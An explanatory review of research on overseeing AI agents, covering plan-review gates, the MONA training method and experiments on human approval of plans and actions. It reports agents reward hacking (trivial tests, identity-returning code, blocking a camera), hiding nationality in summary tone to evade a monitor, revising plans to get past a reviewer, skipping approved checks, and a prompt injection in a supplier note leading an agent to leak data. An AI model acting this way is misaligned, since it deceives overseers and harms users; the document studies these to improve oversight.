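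### A reviewer inside the agent

In one proposal for agents built on language models, the agent's software calls a separate process to predict a plan's good and bad effects before the agent acts on it. If the predicted harm exceeds a threshold, the agent drops the plan or asks a person, and the developer can prevent the user from overriding the review. The verdict never enters training, so training doesn't reward the agent for getting past the reviewer. The proposal assumes that future agents will learn mainly by writing notes about their experience, without changing the model's weights.

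Developers have a good commercial reason to use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what works, because it would probably make the whole loop more capable. But if the reviewer is active during that training, blocked plans earn no reward and the agent learns to write plans that pass. A developer could avoid this by training the agent without the reviewer, freezing its weights, and adding the reviewer only at deployment.

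Even an agent that is no longer being trained can search for a plan the reviewer will accept. If it may revise a rejected plan until one passes, it can do this on a small scale within a single run. Its notes could also record which plans passed. A limit on retries, such as Claude Code's limit on blocked actions, helps.

### MONA

All of these proposals leave the reviewer to catch a bad plan after the agent has thought of it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a Google DeepMind training method meant to stop agents from learning certain bad plans.

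The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward together and would not earn it separately. It is the training counterpart of harm by combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it credits each step with the rewards that follow. At each step it maximises

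r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the expected rewards for the next steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If step one makes a large reward possible at step three, training reinforces step one, whether or not anybody understands the connection.

MONA removes the later terms. The agent takes a step, and an overseer judges how good it is now (rᴵ) and how useful it seems likely to be later (rᴬ). The overseer must not base the second score on what actually happens later. Training then adjusts the agent's behaviour at that step to maximise

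rᴵ + rᴬ

and no reward from later steps flows back. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post about the method, compare what people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Other research tries to widen the beam, while MONA removes the agent's incentive to leave it.

#### The experiments

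Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both in the main comparison. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

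In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher than that, and its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an otherwise identical English applicant as having "very little disposable income". The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to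 its performance.

An action reviewer would probably have passed each of the ordinary agent's steps, as the monitor did with the summaries. A plan reviewer would have seen "summarise the application without nationality, then decide", which is what the agent was supposed to do. The researchers found the hidden signal by changing the nationality and running the case again. They had also once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. The penalty therefore probably didn't teach the agent to hide it. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

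The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects it. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect twice the reward. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera more often. When training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA removed this behavior.

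#### Where the approval comes from

The protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on results. In the loan setting, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether that copy made the rewarded decision. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who tries a plan in a simulator and approves whatever scores well can cause the same problem.

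The other difficulty is getting good approval. The overseer in the main Camera Dropbox experiment had perfect foresight, which the researchers computed from the correct solution. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that overseer with simple learned classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The first two rows below come from the original experiment's released data, and the third comes from Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

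| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect foresight | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because that agent usually failed to push even one box into the hole and so had little chance to cheat with two. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

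#### What MONA costs and what it misses

MONA has the same drawback as a cautious overseer, because the agent doesn't learn good strategies that nobody can recognise in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. The agent can still become better than an expert, though. If the overseer scores each action by the reward the expert would go on to earn after it, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. In January 2025 the researchers advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

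It also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, so the argument about graders still applies, though the search is smaller. An agent might also carry out a scheme it gets no reward for, either because each step happens to look best to the overseer or because the agent picked up a harmful goal in some other way.

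Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough that the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within one, but large enough that an overseer can judge each step's purpose. In the comments under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah suggests that one step for an agent that operates a computer might contain about 100 clicks and similar operations. Approving a step of that size is more like reviewing a short plan than reviewing one action.

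### From training to the gate

Approving individual steps during training can remove some of the danger that plan review is meant to catch, but the overlap is limited. MONA discourages schemes whose value the overseer can't see, and a plan reviewer might well miss those too. Plan review is most useful for combinations of steps like the one in the backup example. An agent can propose such a combination without any reward having taught it to, because it misunderstood the request or didn't know these were the only backups. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested plan review on their trained agents, so how much it would still add is unknown.

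MONA's protection comes from what the agent learns in training, so reviewing single actions at run time doesn't provide it either. An agent trained on final outcomes may already have learned to spread a scheme over steps that each pass review.

The argument about competitiveness mostly applies to a gate too. A reviewer who rejects every plan that is hard to follow also blocks useful ones, and users may respond by switching the review off. The argument about fooling the grader applies only partly, because a gate whose verdicts aren't used in training puts little pressure on the agent to deceive, especially if the agent gets few retries. But if the developer later trains on the log of approved and rejected plans, the gate becomes a grader, and the next version of the agent learns what its reviewers tend to accept.

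## Experiments in which people review plans

The value of having people review plans depends on how often they notice a problem in a plan and how carefully they check the agent after approving one. Researchers have started to measure both. The three most relevant experiments differ in what they compared and whether they measured harm, errors or opinions.

### Supervising agents on live websites

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. In their study, 48 people used four oversight strategies to supervise agents that operate ordinary websites. The strategies, some of which relied on a plan, differed in how they split decisions between person and agent and in how involved the person was.

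The researchers measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often the supervisor managed to intervene once such an action was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally large improvement in stopping those that still occurred.

Fewer problematic actions can mean less harm even if supervisors get no better at stopping them. Suppose 40 of 100 runs without a plan lead to a problematic action and supervisors stop half of those, so 20 go through. If planning cuts the 40 to 20 and supervisors still stop half, only 10 go through. (These numbers are invented.)

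It is less clear that the review caused the benefit. A supervisor may have removed a risky step from the plan. But writing a plan may also have kept the agent on task even if nobody read it, in which case a developer could get the benefit without a reviewer. An experiment could test this by adding a comparison group whose agents write plans that nobody reviews.

Chen and colleagues' weaker result on stopping actions also has more than one possible explanation. If plan review removes the obvious problems, the remaining ones may be harder to spot, so a supervisor who stops the same share of them may be doing better. Or people may watch less closely after approving a plan. Participants' accounts suggest that people intervened when a risky moment seemed to need a decision, and that having the controls to intervene was not enough. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and trust differed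 most clearly between contexts.

Showing people an agent's plan can also draw their attention away from its actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. The interface showed the agent's written plan next to its live actions. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Supervision still helped people avoid the dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they were cautious and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected.

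### Editing plans and checking actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated the two kinds of review more cleanly. In the study, 248 people were given six everyday tasks and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. The agent worked in a simulation, so it made no real payments or bookings. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it was carried out, some could check each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people.

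People who edited plans could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. People who checked actions could approve the proposed action, give feedback so that the agent tried again, or choose a different action themselves. All four groups were asked whether they trusted the plan, but the agent continued even if they answered "no". Because every group saw the plan, the experiment tests the effect of being able to edit it rather than the effect of seeing it.

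The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct result.

| Task | The agent's plan | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros, then sell dollars | Both trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
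| Book a TV repair | A final step that matches no available tool | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but plan editing had a significant effect on two tasks, helping with the currency trades and hurting with the alarms.

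Average success was 53% with "actions only" and 56% with "both", which adds plan review to action review. Adding plan review was associated with a rise of about 9 percentage points on the three tasks with flawed plans and a fall of 3 on the three with correct plans. If those figures held elsewhere, letting people edit plans would raise overall success only where more than about a quarter of the plans were flawed. That threshold is rough, because most of the differences are small enough to be chance.

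In the currency task, the agent made an error that only a plan reviewer could fix. The agent's software turned each top-level step of a plan into exactly one action. The plan put both trades under one step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Someone reviewing actions could change the purchase but not add the missing sale. Editing the plan made it possible to split the step in two, though few runs ended correctly even then.

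The trip to Japan shows the reverse. The plan was fine, but when the agent had to choose among several itineraries, it tended to pick one that didn't match the request. Nobody could have seen this error in the plan, but people who checked actions could correct it. Their success rate was about 20 percentage points higher, although more than three quarters of their runs still failed.

The same task gives a first hint about whether working on a plan makes people check actions less carefully. The group that had edited plans had a 22% success rate in correcting the itinerary, against 23% for the group that had only seen the plan. With about 60 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of 10 percentage points. It also can't show whether seeing and judging a plan makes people less careful, since both groups had done that.

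### Why editing made some plans worse

The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. Plans that people could not edit averaged 3.8, while plans from the two editing groups averaged 3.6 and 3.7, a small but significant drop. The alarm plan's score fell the most, from 5 to 4.3 in the group that edited plans without checking actions.

Part of the reason is that three of the six plans already had the top score, so edits could only lower their scores or leave them unchanged. Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one.

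The way people edited the plans probably added to the damage. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Deleting a step also deleted everything listed under it, including details the agent needed to fill in an action's arguments. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, but a line that looks redundant to a person can be the agent's only source for a date or an account number.

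Participants also had to guess how the software would turn their words into actions. The last step of the TV repair plan told the agent to send the user the reservation number, but the agent had no tool for that, so it submitted the repair request a second time. A reviewer would need to know which tools the agent had to see that this step was a problem. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan, so that people can see the effect of an edit before they approve it.

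### Why people trusted flawed plans

The trust question roughly indicates how these participants would have done with the power to reject plans. Among people who could not edit, about 13% distrusted the flawed plans and about 13% distrusted the correct ones, averaged over the three tasks. If every "no" had stopped the agent, their review would have blocked good and bad plans at about the same rate.

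Being able to edit didn't help people judge the result. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a top-scoring plan or distrusted any other. Trust was calibrated about half the time in all four groups. On the three tasks that started with flawed plans, it was calibrated at most 27% of the time in any group.

He and colleagues think the plans misled people by looking orderly. Each had numbered steps in a sensible sequence and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". Another mostly left the plans alone because they "looked fine", and realised later that a couple had needed more work. The currency plan listed both trades and both amounts, so a person comparing it with the request would have found nothing missing.

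The result is limited as evidence about safety because participants had to notice that a plan broke a formatting rule or called for a tool the agent lacked. Someone who misses such a flaw might still notice that a plan deletes the only backups. The researchers also paired flawed plans with the tasks that people rated as riskier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of a risky task.

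Editing plans also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while checking actions affected effort and how well people felt they had done. Each kind of involvement lowered people's confidence in the stage they had worked on, but neither significantly changed their general trust in the agent. Mozannar and colleagues hoped that work on the plan would save users work later, but in this experiment, people who edited plans still had the work of checking actions when they did both.

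The model is old, which affects the numbers. Even with a perfect plan, the agent failed about a third of the time, usually because it filled in a wrong argument or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents would rarely fail at setting an alarm, so an action reviewer would have fewer errors to correct. Current agents would also write fewer flawed plans, so an edit would be more likely to make a plan worse. But the remaining flaws may be harder to see.

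### How developers review plans at work

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) studied plan review with current coding agents in *WAYPOINT*. They first interviewed ten people who build software, nine of them at large companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or simply approving them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most one page before accepting a plan, and said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

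Five people accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it afterwards. Those reasons would not apply to a plan that deletes data or sends payments.

Reading a plan carefully would not always have revealed its errors. One interviewee described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The rule was in another team's wiki, and the agent had not found it. Another interviewee said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The plans did not show what the agent had failed to look up, so a reader might not be able to tell that a polished plan rested on a wrong assumption.

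Approving a plan sometimes replaced later checks. One developer barely reviewed finished code, explaining, "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Others trusted plans less, including one who had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some out of the code.

### A more structured plan

Felder and colleagues built a plan-review tool, Waypoint, to address these problems. Its plans list the assumptions the agent has made and label each one as supported by the code, taken from an outside source, due for a later test, or merely asserted. They also list the important decisions, with the alternatives the agent rejected, and anything the agent could not inspect. Each phase ends with criteria the work must meet. Waypoint collapses details that only the agent needs.

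A developer can comment on any part of the plan, reject an assumption, edit the text, or add a criterion. The tool treats assumptions as accepted unless the developer objects. The researchers chose this because they feared that developers would automatically click through a long series of required confirmations.

Sixteen developers then each planned two features for Karakeep, a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen, using Waypoint for one feature and their coding agent's own plan mode for the other. One feature was a trash folder from which users could restore deleted bookmarks. The other let users arrange bookmarks by hand and pin them to the top of a list. Eight developers used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and eight used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers varied the order of tools and tasks. Developers worked on each plan until they were willing to let the agent carry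 it out alone.

#### What reviewers changed

Felder and colleagues split the developers' comments and messages into 137 separate requests, questions and approvals, and sorted them by purpose.

| Purpose | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests, criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correct what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Choose how to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Ask for clarification | 17 | 11 |
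| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Change the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approve a specific part | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

Developers asked for more tests and corrected more of the intended behaviour with Waypoint than with the ordinary plan modes, where they spent more of their requests on making the plan readable. There were 21 revision rounds with each tool. In 7 of the 32 sessions, the developer made no requests.

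Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with an ordinary plan mode. Both figures include time the agent spent rewriting the plan, but they are still well above the three minutes per plan assumed in the earlier example. At these speeds, reviewing the 10,000 plans in that example would take about 3,000 hours with Waypoint and 1,370 with the ordinary plan mode, instead of 500. An organisation could spend that long on only some of its plans. One of the developers said they would use Waypoint for a new feature but switch to the faster plan mode for a small bug fix.

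#### Control without better understanding

Developers rated their sense of control at 4.13 out of 5 on average with Waypoint, compared with 3.25 with the ordinary plan modes. They also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions (3.81 against 3.13) and were more willing to let the agent work alone (3.88 against 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do.

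A short quiz did not confirm this. Two questions covered the codebase and one covered how the plan handled a particular requirement, and scores did not differ significantly between the tools. With 16 people and three questions, the quiz could have missed a real improvement. But the developers became more willing to hand over control without measurably understanding more, which could be dangerous if a plan contained a serious flaw. The researchers planted no flaws, so the experiment did not test whether Waypoint helps people catch them.

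#### What happened to the approved plans

Felder and colleagues then had the agents carry out all 32 approved plans without human help, and added 16 runs of the two tasks with no plan. All 48 resulting programs passed every test of the requested behaviour, so neither planning nor plan review made any difference on this measure.

The tests were too easy to be conclusive. They covered the database and the server but not the user interface. One program passed them all even though the agent had stopped before making the planned web and mobile changes and left code that failed an automatic type check.

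The researchers therefore followed 51 requests that developers had made during review and that appeared in the approved plan. The agents carried out 31 of 33 (94%) with Waypoint and 11 of 18 (61%) with the ordinary plan modes.

Of the seven commitments broken under the ordinary plan modes, six concerned tests, a final check or working in small increments, and the seventh concerned how to organise the code. None concerned what the software should do. For example, one developer had the agent add a last step comparing the result with every requirement, but the agent finished without doing it, even though it was in the approved plan. With Waypoint, one of the two broken commitments did concern what the software should do. The agent built the server side of a restore function but not the screen for using it.

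Whether an agent skips checks could matter a great deal for safety. In the backup example, a careful reviewer might approve the migration on condition that the agent makes a fresh backup and confirms that it can be restored. If the agent makes the backup but doesn't test it, the final state looks the same as if it had, until someone needs the data.

The gap between 94% and 61% does not isolate the effect of better review, because Waypoint also tells the agent, after approval, to test each criterion and attach a record of the result. That instruction may explain much of the gap. The developers also made different requests with each tool, so Felder and colleagues report the counts without a significance test. They also built Waypoint and judged the commitments themselves.

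Carrying out a Waypoint plan took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 on average, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 for an ordinary plan. The agents added 7.6 tests per program with Waypoint and 3.3 with ordinary plans. They marked 161 of the 210 criteria in the Waypoint plans as met, with evidence for each. The other 49 needed a person's judgment, and nobody was there to give it. Such criteria would also go unjudged if a user approved a plan and left.

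### Prompts and checkpoints

Waypoint is based on the idea that reviewers will find more errors if they look at the assumptions behind a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

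One experiment compared four groups of reviewers. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, another had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and a third did both. The fourth group got no prompt and went straight to the final judgment. The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often, and only these two groups differed significantly on that measure. The assumptions group did not do significantly better than the group with no prompt.

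The result reversed direction in a second analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, with the assumptions group having lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without prompts (odds ratio 0.45). The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that highlighting assumptions will help people catch bad plans. Participants found the what-if prompt more helpful even though it did worse, so their preferences are a poor guide to which prompt works. They could also look for errors in the finished draft, which someone approving a plan before the work starts cannot do.

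Another option is to ask people to check at chosen points during the run. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. When there was an error, people usually checked the result, traced the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. The researchers used this pattern to calculate when a check would save the most time, because an early mistake spoils many later steps if people check too rarely, but there is little point in using an agent if they check too often.

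In an experiment with 48 people, checking an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment measured time rather than harm, and no group reviewed a plan first. Participants checked work the agent had already done instead of approving steps in advance.

### Comparing the experiments

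*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers who check an agent's code, distinguishes three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they did to look for evidence. Effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a planted defect. Someone can feel thorough and spend a long time reading, yet still miss the defect.

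| Study | What the researchers varied | A group without plan review? | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Four ways of supervising an agent | Yes, but the strategies differed in other ways too | Problematic actions, interventions, trust |
| He and colleagues | Editing the plan, checking actions, both or neither | Yes, though everyone judged the plan | Correct results, plan quality, trust, workload |
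| Felder and colleagues | Waypoint or an ordinary plan mode | No, apart from 16 agent runs without a plan | Requests, time, perceived control, commitments kept |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Questions about the plan | No | Errors noticed in the plan and draft |

He and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of plan review, because their groups differed only in what people were allowed to do. Theirs is also the only study in the table to test plan editing both with and without a separate check on actions, which is the comparison needed to tell whether plan review adds safety. But they measured whether tasks succeeded, and although some failures would have cost a real user money, such as a missed currency trade, no task involved an agent doing something clearly dangerous.

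Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring safety by counting problematic actions and whether people stopped them. Their finding is the best experimental support for plan review so far, but it is an association between groups of strategies, and an unreviewed plan might have had the same effect.

Felder and colleagues used the most recent agents and the most realistic work. They found that a better plan format led people to make more substantial requests and feel more in control. Because everyone in the experiment reviewed plans, it can't show that reviewing a plan is safer than not reviewing it.

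A stronger test could keep He and colleagues' four groups but use a current agent and include some tasks in which individually acceptable steps combine to cause harm. Reviewers would need to be able to reject a plan, and some participants should never see a plan. Researchers would need about 200 harmful runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in missed harms from 32% to 20%, as in the earlier model. They would need more if each person reviewed several runs.

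## Experiments in which people approve single actions

Plan review can only add safety where action review fails, so its value depends on how often people approve dangerous actions. In the experiments so far, people approved between about a quarter and well over four-fifths of them. Reviewers did worst when dangerous actions were rare and the reviewers were busy with other work.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

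Anthropic published the largest of these experiments when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

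The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check caught 89% of the same commands. The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, only six more than the check alone. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the check still let 11% through. The testers refused only about 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands the check blocked. Six catches are too few for a precise estimate, but they don't suggest that people are especially good at spotting what the check misses.

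Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue and with *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts because they were tired or in a hurry. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

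Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Sending people fewer prompts would help only if they read the remaining ones more carefully than these testers read their first few.

The 13.6% may be too low for developers working on their own projects, because the testers didn't know the environment and had nothing of their own to lose in it. Each tester saw only one planted command, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless ones, so the figure doesn't show how well they could tell planted commands from harmless ones. Anthropic was also testing its own product and published the results to support a change to it. No group reviewed a plan, so the study can't show whether the same people would have noticed the danger in one.

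### What the approval request shows

People may also approve dangerous actions because the approval prompt gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found repeated cases in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much additional information helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

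Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each group saw a different kind of request. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful only in combination with earlier steps.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
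| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers in the third row, history-aware action review, approved far fewer unsafe requests than those who saw a short description, and only slightly fewer safe ones. Besides the log, they saw the user's original restriction, which the first two groups did not, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. If the restriction caused most of the difference, showing an approved plan beside each action might help in a similar way, but the researchers did not test that.

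The sentence in the last row connects the earlier steps to the pending one. For the invoices, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw rows and would now send it to the auditor, but not whether that breaks the rule. The group that saw this sentence did best, but its advantage over the group with the log could be chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

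As with the spa booking, plan review would probably have missed the danger in the invoice task, because the agent would not have read the supplier's note before writing its plan.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better than Anthropic's testers, even with the shortest prompt. Reviewing was their only task, the session lasted about 20 minutes, and half the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, dangerous requests are rare and the reviewer is usually trying to finish something else. The researchers expect people to get used to approving requests under those conditions. They call their analysis exploratory because they did not preregister it.

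Careful action review is also slow. The earlier time estimate assumed ten seconds per request. At 38.6 seconds, reviewing 40 actions in each of 10,000 runs would take about 4,300 hours instead of 1,100. That is about three times the 1,370 hours estimated earlier for reviewing the plans with ordinary plan modes.

### How much room is left for plan review

The table below uses these measured catch rates in the earlier model of added safety, in place of the invented ones. It keeps the assumptions that 40% of dangers are visible in the plan and that plan review stops 60% of the visible dangers that action review would miss. Each catch rate is applied to all dangers, whether or not they are visible in the plan.

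| Action reviewer | Share caught | Harmful runs missed, out of 100 | Extra runs stopped by plan review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 86 | 21 |
| Hossain and colleagues' group with the log | 67.5% | 33 | 8 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 11 | 3 |

On these assumptions, plan review adds about eight times as much safety when the individual actions are reviewed by distracted people clicking through prompts as when they are reviewed by the automated check. But someone who approves 86% of clearly dangerous commands may not read plans carefully enough to stop 60% of the remaining dangers. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated check allowed. If plan reviewers caught the same share of the visible dangers that the check missed, plan review would stop about two more harmful runs in a thousand.

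The last row probably understates how much plan review could add when actions are harmful only in combination. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous by themselves, and a check that recognises those may still miss two ordinary-looking steps that do damage together.

### Permissions decided in advance

A person who approves a plan decides before the agent acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested another kind of early decision, in which users write standing rules for types of action. Yan preregistered the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data.

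The participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The final sample of 113 people fell into three groups:

- One group approved or refused every action.
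- Another decided only on actions that a language model had referred to them. The model let 8 actions through and referred 10, including all 7 that went beyond the tasks.
- The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Own rules |
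|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the least, an adjusted 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their 14.5-point gap with the other group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions in every group.

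The rules blocked so little mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of the assistant's requests. In this group, 148 actions beyond the task went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

When these participants saw a request that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. That comparison isn't quite fair, because "never" rules had already removed some requests. The blocking rates in the table avoid this problem by counting all seven actions for every participant, and the gap remains.

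Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not collect their reasons for approving. If approving a plan lowered later catch rates by about 20 percentage points, the size of the gap here, the drop would cancel the benefit of plan review in the earlier model.

A plan, though, lists particular purchases, while a rule like "Ask before spending money" leaves every purchase undecided. Someone who has approved a plan may therefore notice that the lounge pass isn't on it.

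The groups were also not fully randomised. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. Among the 94 people from the original sample, the gap between the group that wrote rules and the group that approved every action was 25.0 points, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

The study also gives a small test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful. The first two groups saw the same seven requests that went beyond the task, one group among 18 prompts and the other among 10. The group with fewer prompts blocked slightly fewer of these requests, so cutting the number of prompts did not by itself improve decisions. However, 18 prompts in about two minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

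Some approvals were probably reasonable. In the group that saw every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Yan measured whether people kept the assistant to its assigned tasks, and most of the extra actions would have caused little or no harm.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

People can also watch an agent continuously and step in when something looks wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people each did eight website tasks alone and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, on eight others. Each site contained one dark pattern, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Participants watched recordings of the agent at work. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection.

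The detailed results show that supervised runs did better than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally well in four and worse in two, although the researchers reported an improvement in 14. Avoidance rose most on the ticked box, from 33% to 80%, but fell from 40% to 25% on a site that pushed visitors to register unnecessarily.

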